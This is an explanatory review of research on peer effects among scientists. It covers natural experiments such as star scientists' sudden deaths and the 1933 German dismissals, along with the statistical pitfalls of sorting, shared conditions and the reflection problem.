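# Peer effects and star scientists: evidence from natural experiments in the history of science

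## Peer effects, star scientists and natural experiments

In the economics of science, a peer effect is the change that one researcher's presence, ability or behaviour causes in another researcher's output. If a leading researcher moves into an office beside ten junior ones, the peer effect is the difference between what the ten produce and what they would have produced without the newcomer. Whoever pays for the move wants to know the size of this effect, but its cause matters just as much. If the benefit comes from the newcomer's contacts, or can be delivered well enough by email, the newcomer could work anywhere.

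Peer effects also matter because, as Waldinger (2008) argues in *Peer Effects in Science*, scientists choosing a job may ignore how much they would help their colleagues, so talent can end up in the wrong places. Waldinger defines peer effects broadly, to include joint papers, comments on each other's work and the pressure of having productive people around. A knowledge spillover is a peer effect that works through ideas or know-how passing from one person to another. For example, a junior researcher who stays late because the star next door does is responding to a peer effect, but not to a knowledge spillover.

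A star scientist is someone in the extreme upper tail of output or recognition, but the cutoff varies by study. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) counts an American life scientist as a superstar if they meet any one of seven criteria: very large research funding, very high citations, many patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, a MERIT award from the National Institutes of Health (the main US funder of medical research), appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator, or an early-career prize. This definition yields 10,349 people, roughly 5% of the relevant workforce. They include Nobel laureates but also many scientists who are little known outside their specialty, so estimates for this group may not hold under a stricter definition.

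Incumbents are the researchers already in a department when a colleague arrives or leaves. Co-location means working in the same place, which may be an institution, a building or an office. Azoulay and colleagues count two people as co-located if the same institution employs them, even if they have never met. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran (2015) distinguish closeness in ideas (working on the same topics), in geography (being in the same university department) and in collaboration (having written papers together). The ten juniors in the example are close to the star geographically. The example leaves open whether they are also close in ideas or collaboration, which matters a good deal.

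### How a colleague could matter

Junior scientists may learn from what a star knows. Much of that knowledge is in print and can be read anywhere, so the case for proximity depends on what is not in print, which the physical chemist Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that nobody has managed to set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Collins lists five kinds. The first is concealed, because its owner guards a trick of the trade or a journal has no room for it. The second goes unsaid because expert and visitor are focused on different variables, so one does not think to explain and the other does not think to ask. The third is easier to point at than to describe. The fourth consists of habits whose importance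 the expert has never noticed. The fifth resembles speaking one's native language, which people do without being able to say how.

Collins's main case is the measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. For about twenty years a group in Moscow had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸, while nobody elsewhere got above about 5 × 10⁷. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, then had a Moscow colleague in their own laboratory for a week, and still failed. During another visit, in June 1999, they measured a value above 10⁸. Some of what they had learned was mundane, such as hanging the crystal on a very short thread, not waiting for the best vacuum on every trial run, and adjusting the setup for days before believing a low figure. They also kept trying because they had come to trust the Russian results well before they could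 reproduce them.

An earlier study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. Of the twelve links between laboratories that Collins mapped, only four involved someone moving for a long period. Both cases support the view that contact matters, but neither shows that it has to be permanent, and both concern apparatus. Collins believes that theoretical work has its own tacit component, but offers the laser only as an illustration of it.

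Training works in the same way, but more slowly. A student or junior colleague sees how the star picks problems, when they abandon one, and what they cut from a draft. Regular contact over months or years seems to matter, and sharing a building makes that contact easier, though a supervisor can do some of the training from a distance.

Colleagues may also collaborate, combining their skills to produce papers that neither could have written alone. Working in the same building may help them find each other, but once they have started, they can continue from different cities. Collaborators are often not colleagues anyway. By Waldinger's count, only about 4 percent of papers in German physics in the 1920s and 1930s had a co-author on the teaching staff of the same university.

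A researcher may also work harder to match a productive neighbour, which requires at least being able to see what the neighbour does. *Peer Effects in Academic Research* (Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, 2020) lists role models among the indirect benefits of peers, alongside scientific and administrative help. But a strong neighbour is also a rival for posts, grants and space in journals, and rivalry can block the other channels. Several of the laser laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The most open British laboratory was also the most advanced, and Collins attributes its openness to having the least to fear.

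Borjas and Doran put the tension between spillovers and competition into a simple model of mathematics. Let the number of mathematicians rise by *m* percent. Let φ be the percentage by which total output grows when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and let *s* be the share of output due to resources such as faculty posts and computers. In the simplest version, the amount that one more mathematician adds to output changes by

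(φ − *s*) × *m* percent while resources stay fixed, and φ × *m* percent once resources have grown in step.

With invented values of φ = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, 10 percent more mathematicians would lower individual productivity by 1 percent at first and raise it by 2 percent later. An economist always observes the net effect of the two forces. It could matter a great deal to the ten juniors whether the star brings extra money and posts or takes up existing ones.

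Stars also control access to resources, which Azoulay and colleagues call gatekeeping. A well-placed scientist can steer a colleague towards funding, editors' goodwill or useful collaborators. A star's laboratory space and influence over the dean benefit only local colleagues, but a star can make introductions for colleagues anywhere. Gatekeeping is the awkward channel for policy because if a star merely diverts grants towards friends, the friends publish more, someone else publishes less, and science as a whole may gain little.

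Finally, a star may attract other good people to the department. The department's average output can then rise even if the incumbents' own work does not improve, so careful studies analyze incumbents and recruits separately. Incumbents may still benefit from the department's growth. Waldinger points out that a larger department can offer lighter teaching, courses closer to one's own research and a better chance of finding a colleague with the same interests.

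### Measuring output

The simplest measure of output is the number of papers, which gives a minor note the same weight as a landmark. Most studies therefore also use quality-adjusted output. One method weights each paper by its citations. In Waldinger's example, a researcher publishes two papers in 1932 that other authors cite 5 and 7 times over the next fifty years, so the score for 1932 is 12. Azoulay and colleagues weight each paper by its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often authors cite the journal's average article. This score is available immediately, but it is the same for every article in the journal.

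Bosquet and colleagues divide credit for each paper by its number of authors, so that two people writing together do not seem to double their work. When a star dies or leaves, papers written with the star stop more or less automatically. Azoulay and colleagues, like Waldinger, therefore count separately the papers that colleagues write without the star, to learn whether anything else has changed. Researchers must also judge how long a colleague's influence takes to reach print. Waldinger allows one year for physics, chemistry and mathematics in the 1930s, while Bosquet and colleagues use the following three years for modern economics.

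The records have errors and gaps. The database Waldinger used gave only surnames and initials, and scanning had garbled some of the names. When a paper matched two researchers equally well, each was credited with half of it. Borjas and Doran rely on American Mathematical Society data, which include only citations made after 2000 in a limited set of journals. These flaws mostly make an estimate less precise, but they could also bias it if they affect one group more than another.

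A larger difficulty is that publication records leave out some of the ways colleagues influence each other. Scientists don't publish the bad projects that colleagues talked them out of, and citations seldom acknowledge conversations. A famous co-author may also attract citations that the work would not have earned alone. For the laser builders Collins studied, early articles served mainly to claim priority, and the useful knowledge moved by other routes. Publication data can show that output changed after a colleague arrived or left, but they are much poorer evidence of how the change came about.

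Waldinger also measures the quality of a person's peers, using the average past output of everyone else in the department. If a department's three researchers have past output scores of 10, 20 and 15, peer quality is 17.5 for the first and 12.5 for the second.

### Natural experiments and how to read them

Comparing juniors who work alongside a star with juniors who do not would mislead for two reasons. Able researchers choose, and are chosen by, places with other able researchers (sorting), and it is hard to tell whether a group's behaviour shapes its members or only sums them up (the reflection problem). The remedy is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes some people's colleagues and not others', much as random assignment would. Examples include a sudden death and the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from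 German universities in 1933. Fredriksson, Mörk and Svensson (2021), in *Natural experiments help answer important questions*, stress that, unlike in a clinical trial, nobody running the study controls who receives the treatment, and the people concerned may have had some choice in whether they received it.

Researchers usually analyse such an event with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The figures below are invented and show papers per junior researcher per year.

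| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments where a star arrives | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Departments where no star arrives | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | **+0.2** |

After subtracting the general rise in output, the star's estimated effect is 0.2 extra papers a year per junior, or two a year from ten juniors. The estimate would be 0.7 if we only compared the two groups afterwards, and 0.6 if we only compared the first group with its own past, which would include the general rise.

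*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind that answer. The two groups must be on parallel trends, meaning that without the star both would have gained 0.4. If a department attracts a star because the department is already improving, this condition fails, so an arrival that nobody in the department chose is much stronger evidence. Colleagues must also not anticipate the event. If they know that a star is dying, they may rearrange their work early. Azoulay and colleagues began with 248 scientists who had died while still active and dropped 136 whose deaths colleagues could have foreseen. Finally, the event must not affect the comparison group. This is hard to ensure in science because the co-authors of the 10,349 superstars make up 65% of the relevant workforce, so almost anyone in a comparison group may have some link to the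 person who died.

Most of these studies use fixed effects, which control for every constant difference between people, pairs or departments. A fixed effect for each person compares researchers with their own averages, whether they always write six papers a year or two. Fixed effects do not control for differences that change over time, such as a department's new laboratory.

Stars die in different years, so there is often no single before and after period. Economists long handled this with one regression containing fixed effects for every person and every year. Baker and colleagues warn that when effects vary, such a regression can get the size of the effect wrong, or even its sign, partly because it uses people whose star died earlier as the comparison for people whose star dies now. Azoulay and colleagues had already noticed this problem, and matched each affected co-author with a similar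 scientist whose star collaborator lived.

This problem may not undermine much of the older literature. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 such analyses from 116 economics papers. Newer methods changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0 to 14.9% of comparisons, but much of that was noise. Hull puts the chance that a statistically significant older estimate has the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4%. The exercise covers only simple designs, and a study whose groups were never on parallel trends is still unreliable.

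An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation in a cause, used to estimate the cause's effect without the bias of self-selection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that departments hit by dismissals refill some posts but end up four colleagues smaller than they would have been, and that each remaining professor writes 0.2 fewer papers a year as a result. The first step estimates the loss of four colleagues, and the second divides the fall in output by that loss, giving 0.05 fewer papers a year per missing colleague. This works only if the dismissals affected output solely through the loss of colleagues. Waldinger reasonably worries that the professors who stayed may also have taken on extra teaching, or worked harder because chairs had become vacant.

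Even a sound estimate applies only to people whose situation the event changed, as Fredriksson and colleagues explain. The question about the ten juniors concerns an arrival, but many of the cleanest events are losses. A colleague's death does not undo what that colleague has already taught, so the damage from losing a star may be smaller than the benefit of having had one. Bosquet and colleagues are unusual in studying arrivals. They use a national contest that, until 2015, placed newly promoted economics professors in French universities. Candidates chose posts in order of rank, the universities could not refuse them, and low-ranked candidates had little choice of where to go.

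The evidence on star hires and on the biotechnology firms that grew up around star scientists is weaker, because there is usually no comparable outside event. Someone decided to make the hire or start the firm, often for reasons connected with the outcome.

| Event or setting | Who is affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden death of a star scientist | The star's co-authors | Quality-adjusted publications |
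| Sudden death of a star scientist | Outsiders who might enter the star's field | New papers in the field |
| Dismissals of 1933 | Doctoral students in German mathematics | Later academic careers |
| Dismissals of 1933 | Professors who stayed, and their departments | Publications and citations |
| Arrival of émigré scientists in the United States | American researchers and inventors in the same fields | Papers and patents |
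| A department hires a star | Incumbents and later recruits | Output of incumbents, quality of recruits |
| Star bioscientists at work in a region | New biotechnology firms | Where and when firms start |
| Forced moves and arranged meetings | Pairs of scientists brought together or separated | Joint research |
| Spread of computer networks and remote work | Colleagues who work at a distance | Collaboration and output |

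## Why comparing researchers with good and bad colleagues misleads

Suppose researchers in strong departments publish three papers a year each, and researchers in weak ones publish one. Peer effects could explain all of the difference or none of it. Sorting alone could explain it, if the strong departments hired people who would write three papers a year anywhere. So could shared conditions such as better laboratories, which would raise output even if colleagues never spoke. The reflection problem remains even without sorting or shared conditions, and a study that deals with one of these three problems can still reach a wrong conclusion because of another.

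### Sorting

*Departmental Effects on Scientific Productivity* (1990) used 179 job changes by chemists, biologists, physicists and mathematicians to test whether good departments hire the best scientists or make scientists better. Scientists who moved to more prestigious departments became more productive. The department may have caused the rise, or it may have hired people whose best work was about to appear and whose output would have risen without the move. Studies with fixed effects for each person have the same problem. *Do Large Departments Make Academics More Productive?*, by Bosquet and Combes, uses such controls and finds that a department's characteristics can explain as much of an academic's publication record as the academic's own characteristics do. Fixed effects remove constant differences in talent, but they don't account for the tendency of departments to hire people whose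 output is already rising.

*Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) documents sorting directly. Before the 1960s nobody could count citations systematically. In November 1963 Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information published the first Science Citation Index, which listed the citations that appeared in 613 journals during 1961. The institute skipped 1962 and 1963 and resumed with 1964. A hiring committee in the late 1960s could therefore look up a citation that a chemist had received in *Nature* in 1961, but not one from 1962. Modern databases contain both, so Hager and colleagues could compare the citations that committees could see with those they could not.

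They linked the citations to faculty lists covering 27,315 scientists in 1,477 American departments in 1969, and ranked each scientist's department by the average citations of the scientist's colleagues. A naive study of peer effects might well measure peers the same way. Scientists who stood 10 percentiles higher in visible citations worked in departments that ranked 2.5 percentiles higher, compared with only 0.6 percentiles for invisible citations. Good colleagues may well help a scientist earn citations, but there is no obvious reason they would help mainly with the ones that Garfield's staff happened to record.

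Visible citations tended to be more recent and might have come from better journals, so Hager and colleagues looked separately at citations from journals that the index covered, but in years when the index did not appear. These predicted a scientist's department no better than other invisible citations did. Employment histories are also consistent with departments using the index. Scientists who ranked 10 percentiles higher in visible citations were 17.5% more likely to move to a higher-ranked department between 1956 and 1969, and about 5% less likely to leave academia. The extra moves were to distant departments and to departments that had not previously cited the newcomer, where a committee would have had the most to learn from the index.

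Over the same period, the correlation between scientists' citation ranks and their departments' ranks rose by 61%. A new reference book caused part of that increase, though other factors, such as federal money flowing to leading departments, may also have contributed. An economist who took the increase as a sign that colleagues had come to matter more would have been misled.

### Shared conditions

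Visible citations also helped scientists win grants. Those who ranked 10 percentiles higher were 19% more likely to receive one from the National Science Foundation. Recognised scientists may therefore gain better colleagues and better resources at the same time, and their output may rise because of the resources rather than the colleagues.

Waldinger gives the example of a new laboratory that the economist analysing the data doesn't know about. Everyone in the building publishes more, so each researcher's output rises with their colleagues' output, even though none of them influenced the others. This could happen even if a lottery had assigned the researchers to the building, so random assignment alone does not solve the problem.

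Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, demonstrates this with first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigns roommates at random among students with similar preferences. Among 1,589 students, those whose roommates had a grade average one point higher had averages 0.11 points higher. Yet students' grades were unrelated to their roommates' scores on the SAT, an admissions test taken before they met, although students' own SAT scores predicted their grades well. Angrist concludes that roommates' grades move together because of conditions they share, which could include a noisy corridor.

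Bruce Sacerdote, who first analysed the Dartmouth roommates, had interpreted much the same pattern as evidence of peer effects. That interpretation is still possible, because an SAT score does not measure how hard a roommate works during the year. But whoever assigns the rooms knows only the score, and these figures suggest that using it would not raise anyone's grades. A department has a similar problem when hiring, since it sees a candidate's past record and must guess the rest.

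### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that a further difficulty remains even without sorting and shared conditions. A person may respond to what the group does, which Manski calls an endogenous effect, or to what the group's members are like, which is an exogenous or contextual effect. A junior researcher may write more because colleagues are writing a lot this year, or because those colleagues are knowledgeable, however little they are publishing.

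The standard model, which Cohen-Cole (2004) describes as a workhorse of the field, contains both effects:

yᵢ = α + βȳ + γx̄ + δxᵢ + uᵢ

Here yᵢ is researcher i's output, and xᵢ is a characteristic fixed beforehand, such as ability. Their averages in the researcher's group are ȳ and x̄. The coefficient β is the endogenous effect, γ is the contextual effect, and δ is the effect of the researcher's own ability. The constant α is the same for everyone, and uᵢ stands for everything else and averages zero in every group.

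Averaging the equation over the group gives

ȳ = α + βȳ + (γ + δ)x̄

and, as long as β is less than 1, solving for ȳ gives

ȳ = (α + (γ + δ)x̄) / (1 − β).

The group's average output therefore depends only on its average ability. Putting this expression back into the first equation yields

yᵢ = α/(1 − β) + ((γ + βδ)/(1 − β)) x̄ + δxᵢ + uᵢ.

An economist with perfect data can estimate the constant, the coefficient on x̄ and the coefficient on xᵢ. These three estimates can't determine the model's four unknowns, and more data of the same kind won't separate β from γ.

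| | Feedback version | Ability version |
|---|---|---|
| β, response to colleagues' output | 0.5 | 0 |
| γ, response to colleagues' ability | 0 | 1 |
| δ, effect of own ability | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient on x̄, (γ + βδ)/(1 − β) | 1 | 1 |
| Social multiplier, 1/(1 − β) | 2 | 1 |

Both versions predict that a researcher whose colleagues are one unit more able will write one more paper. Their predictions differ when something raises output without changing anyone's ability. Suppose a grant pays for an assistant who helps one member of a ten-person group write ten extra papers. The group's average rises by 1, and in the ability version nothing more happens. In the feedback version, everyone responds to the higher average by writing half a paper more, which raises the average again, and so on. The average eventually rises by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the group writes twenty extra papers instead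 of ten.

Anyone who claims that stars "multiply" the output of those around them should therefore explain which version they mean. The coefficient on x̄ can support the claim that colleagues produce more when a star is present. The claim that each gain sets off further gains needs evidence about β, which this coefficient does not provide. Applying a multiplier to the coefficient would also be a mistake, because it already includes any feedback. The distinction also matters for choosing stars, since a brilliant scientist who becomes dean and stops publishing would still help colleagues in the ability version but would lower their output in the feedback version.

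The combined coefficient is enough to answer the narrower question of what happens to ten juniors when an abler colleague joins them, so the reflection problem is less serious for a study of hiring than for a theory of why hiring works.

Manski also showed that economists need to know in advance who influences whom. In the 1991 working paper, Manski imagines a researcher with data on students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that students look to others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data fit the theory that only the group matters. If the researcher assumes that they look to everyone of the same ethnicity, the same data fit the theory that the group does not matter at all. A scientist's peers might be the department, the few people in it who share a specialty, or collaborators on another continent, and publication records alone cannot show which.

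Cohen-Cole suggests a way to separate β and γ, which can work if people respond to several groups at once, such as a department and a circle of distant co-authors. Angrist has little faith in a related approach based on networks of friends, because friends who merely share an unmeasured taste can produce the same statistical pattern as friends who influence each other.

### Angrist's critique and the replies to it

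Angrist goes further than Manski. He argues that the usual calculations often produce a definite answer, but one that would look like a peer effect even if nobody influenced anybody.

The simplest example is a regression of each researcher's output on the average output of the whole department. If members average 2 papers in one department and 5 in another, both the department average and the typical member's output are 3 papers higher in the second, so the coefficient is exactly 1. It would be 1 with any data. Leaving each researcher out of their own average removes this tautology, but the coefficient then measures only how similar colleagues are, whatever the reason.

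Estimates of the social multiplier have a similar weakness. Angrist shows that the multiplier in Manski's model is approximately the slope relating ability to output across group averages, divided by the same slope across individuals. Anything that makes the group slope steeper will therefore look like a multiplier.

Edward Glaeser, Sacerdote and José Scheinkman had found such a pattern in data on Dartmouth fraternities and sororities. Students who drank beer in high school were about 10 percentage points more likely to join one. When the economists compared room averages, the figure was still about 10 points, but it rose to 14.5 for dormitory floors and 23.2 for buildings. The implied multipliers were roughly 1, 1.4 and 2.2, which they took to mean that social forces are stronger in larger groups. Angrist points out that there were only 57 buildings, and that the standard error (the typical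 size of a chance error) grew from 4 points for rooms to 19 for buildings. With an error that large, an estimate of 23 is no evidence that the true figure exceeds 10.

Measurement error can create an apparent peer effect even in very large samples. Using census records of 729,695 men in their forties, Angrist found that an extra year of a man's own schooling was associated with about 7.6% higher wages, and an extra year in his state's average schooling with a further 2.9%. When he added random errors to the schooling figures, those errors alone raised the apparent benefit of living among educated people to 4.6%. The errors make the data on each man's schooling less accurate but largely cancel out in the state average, so some of the effect of his own schooling appears to be an effect of the average.

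Studies of scientists can have the same bias. A few years of publications measure one person's ability poorly, but a department's average is steadier. If able researchers cluster together, their colleagues' average partly indicates their own ability, so the regression's estimate of the colleagues' effect will include some of the effect of that ability.

A policy based on such estimates failed when it was tested in an experiment. Scott Carrell, Sacerdote and James West had estimated that weaker students at the United States Air Force Academy gained from classmates with high verbal scores. New cadets were then randomly assigned to squadrons, some of which had a mix of students designed to exploit this effect. Grades did not improve overall, and the weaker cadets, whom the plan was supposed to help, seem to have done slightly worse. Carrell and colleagues blamed cliques within the squadrons,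 while Angrist suspects that the original estimates were spurious.

Not everyone accepts that so little evidence of peer effects remains. In *On the Nature of Peer Effects in Academic Achievement*, Feld and Zölitz (2014) studied university students randomly assigned to teaching groups, and used a placebo analysis to measure the biases Angrist described in their own data. They report that abler classmates raised grades slightly on average but harmed low-ability students.

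Caeyers and Fafchamps, in *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, describe a bias in the opposite direction. Nobody is their own peer, so the best person in any group has worse peers than everyone else in it. This can hide a real peer effect, so small estimates can mislead as well as large ones. They offer a correction, but it requires assumptions about shared conditions.

Angrist wants studies to separate the people whose output they measure from the peers who might influence them, and to use changes in those peers that are unrelated to the people being measured. The studies in Angrist's survey that meet this standard mostly find little peer influence. But they cover schoolchildren and families who received housing vouchers, so they are weak evidence that the same is true of physicists.

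### The French contest for economics professors

Bosquet and colleagues come close to Angrist's standard with their study of the French contest. Their data cover 4,209 researchers in 83 departments between 1990 and 2007. They divide economics into 18 fields and focus on contest winners ranked among the last ten, who had the least choice of where to go. When one of these winners who works in labour economics joins a department, its average output per person rises in that field but not in, say, international trade. They use these arrivals as an instrumental variable for the quality of a researcher's peers in each field.

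Ordinary comparisons, with fixed effects for people and departments, show no sign that a more productive department as a whole makes its members more productive. Within a field, however, when colleagues average one more paper a year, the same method estimates that each researcher publishes about 0.41 more in that field. The instrumental-variable estimate is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.12. Sorting would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is smaller than the standard error, so we can't infer much from it about how much sorting there was.

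An effect of 0.30 is smaller than it may seem, because it is the effect of raising the average output of all colleagues by one paper a year. In a department of fifty, a newcomer who writes one paper a year in a field raises that average by only 1/50. Each colleague then writes about 0.006 more papers a year, which adds up to 0.3 papers across all fifty.

About half of the effect comes from papers written with co-authors outside the researcher's department, so peers appear to help in ways other than co-authoring. The estimates for solo papers and for papers written with departmental colleagues are smaller, and neither is clearly different from zero. Younger researchers gain more than older ones. Men gain, while the estimate for women is negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

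Some bias may remain, because low-ranked candidates still had some choice and may have favoured departments that were improving in their field. Bosquet and colleagues reply that distance from the previous job drove candidates' choices, and that a department's strength in the candidate's field did not matter after accounting for distance. For the last ten candidates, however, this finding is too imprecise to rule out a moderate preference for stronger departments. Some winners may also have commuted from their old universities, but the estimate is similar (0.35) for those who moved more than 250 kilometres.

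The main measure of a peer's quality includes papers written after the peer arrived, which colleagues or new resources may have encouraged. When Bosquet and colleagues count only earlier papers, the estimate falls to 0.18 but is still distinguishable from zero. They also don't control for everything that might lift a whole department in a particular year, such as new funding that also pays for a new post.

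The published version of the study, from 2022, adds that part of the effect comes from researchers switching fields. If a trade economist takes up labour economics after a labour economist arrives, output in labour economics rises even if the trade economist writes no more papers. The newcomer has influenced a colleague, but a university that wanted more research has gained less than the headline estimate suggests. The estimate for whole departments is too imprecise to show how much less, because its standard error is 0.27, which makes it compatible with both no effect and an effect of 0.3.

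### Deaths and dismissals

A sudden death, or the German government's dismissal of professors in 1933, removes the choice that causes sorting, since neither depends on how the remaining researchers' work is going. Economists can also separate subjects from peers, as Angrist demands, by measuring the output of those who remain and treating the colleagues they lost only as the cause. Difference-in-differences can then account for shared conditions, provided nothing else happened to the affected group at the same time.

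Economists still cannot use the event to separate β from γ, because a colleague's ability and output disappear together. In both versions of the invented example, when a loss lowers the group's average ability by one unit, each remaining researcher publishes one fewer paper. Waldinger's study of the dismissals estimates the combined effect without trying to separate the two. It fixes each scientist's quality at their average output between 1925 and 1932, so Einstein counts the same in a year when he published little as in a year when he published a lot. To isolate β, an economist would need an event that changed colleagues' output but not their ability, such as an illness that kept a star from writing but still let them talk with colleagues.

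Losing a star also removes advice, contacts, laboratory space and an example to follow, all at once. To learn which mattered, economists have to look at whose work suffers. If the star's ideas mattered, the loss should hurt people working on the same problems, even in other cities. If daily contact mattered, the loss should hurt colleagues in the same building, including those who worked on something else.

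## Deaths of star scientists and the output of their collaborators

Azoulay and colleagues study 112 American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. Heart attacks were the most common cause, but some drowned, died in plane crashes or were murdered. On average, these stars died at 57, having published about 140 papers and won nearly $11 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

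To find the collaborators, they matched the names on the stars' papers with an annual roster of American medical school faculty. They kept the 5,267 coauthors whose names were unambiguous, an average of 47 per star. Most of these ties were loose. The median coauthor had written one paper with the star, the average pair had last published together nine years before the death, and only 12% worked at the same institution. The results therefore mostly describe past collaborators who did not see the star every day.

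For 5,064 of these coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues found a match among the coauthors of superstars who had not died. The two had to be similar in career age (years since their highest degree), past output, the number and recency of their papers with the star, and the star's citations. The main equation then predicts a coauthor's quality-adjusted output in a given year:

expected output = exp(β₀ + β₁ × after death + career-age effect + year effect + pair effect)

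"After death" changes from 0 to 1 the year after the star dies, and the pair effect is a fixed effect for each coauthor-star pair. Because the model is exponential, β₁ measures a proportional change. For example, if β₁ is −0.086, the death multiplies expected output by exp(−0.086), or about 0.918, a fall of 8.2%.

### The size and timing of the loss

That is the main estimate, with a standard error of 0.025. When Azoulay and colleagues count only papers written without the star, the coefficient is −0.054 (standard error 0.024), a fall of 5.3%. These two estimates are the source of the "5 to 8%" they report.

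The loss grows over time. It becomes distinguishable from zero three to four years after the death, and output shows no sign of recovering in the fifteen years plotted, although only the earlier deaths can be followed for that long. Grief, by contrast, would probably make output drop at once and then recover. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take some years to use up the star's last ideas and may not feel the star's absence until their next grant application, since NIH grants usually last three to five years.

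The decline was steeper for highly cited papers, though citation data for individual articles exist only for the 28% of coauthors who were superstars themselves. These coauthors' output of papers in the most-cited 1% fell by 15%, compared with about 7% for all their papers.

An 8% fall per person is a large loss when summed over all of a star's coauthors. In a version of the analysis that measures the loss in absolute terms, each coauthor loses about 1.5 impact-factor points a year. Across 47 coauthors, that comes to 72 points a year, nearly as much as four average coauthors produce. Excluding papers written with the star, the loss is closer to the output of two and a half coauthors.

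As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned made-up dates of death to the comparison group, and the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. The result for the 136 stars with foreseeable deaths, most of whom died of cancer, is harder to interpret. The coefficient is only −0.038 (0.021), and for papers written without the star it is 0.001 (0.020). If coauthors' output falls because they lose a source of ideas, it should also fall after a foreseeable death. Azoulay and colleagues think that coauthors, and perhaps the dying stars, prepared for the loss. That is plausible, but it would also mean that some of the damage from a sudden death comes from the surprise.

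The estimated loss shrank as the study developed. In December 2007 Azoulay and colleagues had a sample of 137 stars and reported that coauthors' output fell by 8 to 18% after a star died. A year later they had 161 stars and reported a fall of 5 to 10%. Both samples included some deaths that colleagues could have foreseen. For the July 2009 revision, which preceded publication in 2010, they kept only the 112 sudden deaths. They found in every version that coauthors lose output, but some of their findings about which coauthors lose most did not hold throughout.

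### Which collaborators lose most

To find out why output falls, Azoulay and colleagues test whether it falls more for some coauthors than for others. Each coefficient below is the difference between the named group and the remaining coauthors, so a negative number means the named group lost more. As a rule of thumb, an estimate must be about twice its standard error before we can rule out chance.

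| Group | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 3 to 9 papers with the star (compared with 1 or 2) | −0.044 | 0.041 |
| Wrote 10 or more papers with the star (compared with 1 or 2) | −0.026 | 0.068 |
| Published with the star in the last three years | −0.022 | 0.038 |
| Star had recently sat on an NIH review panel | +0.042 | 0.064 |
| Each additional tie between the star and a recent NIH panel member | +0.011 | 0.013 |
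| Star in the most central quarter of the coauthor network | −0.031 | 0.046 |
| Former trainee of the star | +0.056 | 0.069 |
| Worked at the same institution as the star | +0.042 | 0.043 |
| In the top quarter for overlap with the star's topics | −0.115 | 0.059 |
| Only ever shared the middle of an author list with the star | +0.104 | 0.060 |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | −0.082 | 0.047 |
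| Star in the top quarter for NIH funding | −0.026 | 0.050 |

If coauthors' output fell mainly because their teams had lost a necessary skill, it should have fallen much more for frequent and recent collaborators than for others. It seems to have fallen slightly more for them, but the differences are well within the range of chance. There is also little evidence of gatekeeping, since output did not fall more for coauthors of stars with links to NIH panels, or for coauthors of especially well-funded stars. Azoulay and colleagues do not rule out gatekeeping altogether, because a star might, for instance, have had influence with journal editors.

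The decline in coauthors' output differed most by how much their research topics overlapped with the star's. Librarians tag each biomedical article with standard subject headings, and Azoulay and colleagues counted the headings that the star and coauthor shared in papers they had not written together. For the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap, the coefficients imply a fall in output of about 17%, compared with 6.5% for everyone else. Coauthors of highly cited stars also seem to have lost more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that output fell because coauthors lost the star's ideas, and that the people who depended on those ideas formed an "invisible college", a community that shares a research area but not necessarily a workplace.

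This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only one of the twelve differences in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only barely. The results for coauthors who had only ever appeared alongside the star as fellow middle authors also complicate the interpretation. In the life sciences, such coauthors may hardly have met the star, and their output does not seem to have fallen after the star's death. If a star's ideas helped everyone working on the same topic, personal contact should matter less than this result suggests.

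After a star died, the output of coauthors at the star's own institution fell no more than that of coauthors elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval rules out an extra decline of more than about 4%. Waldinger likewise found that German professors' output fell when they lost coauthors in 1933, but not when they lost other colleagues in their department.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against concluding that proximity has no value. Their estimate combines the loss of any local knowledge spillovers, the loss of the star's protection in competition for resources such as laboratory space, and whatever the institution did to make up for the death. If a university quickly hired a replacement, a real local loss might not show up in the estimate.

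### Younger collaborators and trainees

The loss in output shrinks steadily with the coauthor's career age and is not distinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years past their degree. The average coauthor in the study was 24 years past the degree when the star died, so the average loss understates the loss for younger faculty. Output fell by 15% among coauthors who had no other superstar collaborator, about 28% of the sample. Having an independent NIH grant did not reduce the loss, but members of the National Academy of Sciences and others of similar standing lost almost no output.

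This suggests that a star matters most to people who are still establishing themselves, but the study includes no students or postdoctoral researchers because its roster lists only faculty. Azoulay and colleagues say they are measuring influence between laboratories, not mentorship. The "former trainees" in the table were already faculty members, at least five years past their degree, so anyone who left science after losing a supervisor is not in the data.

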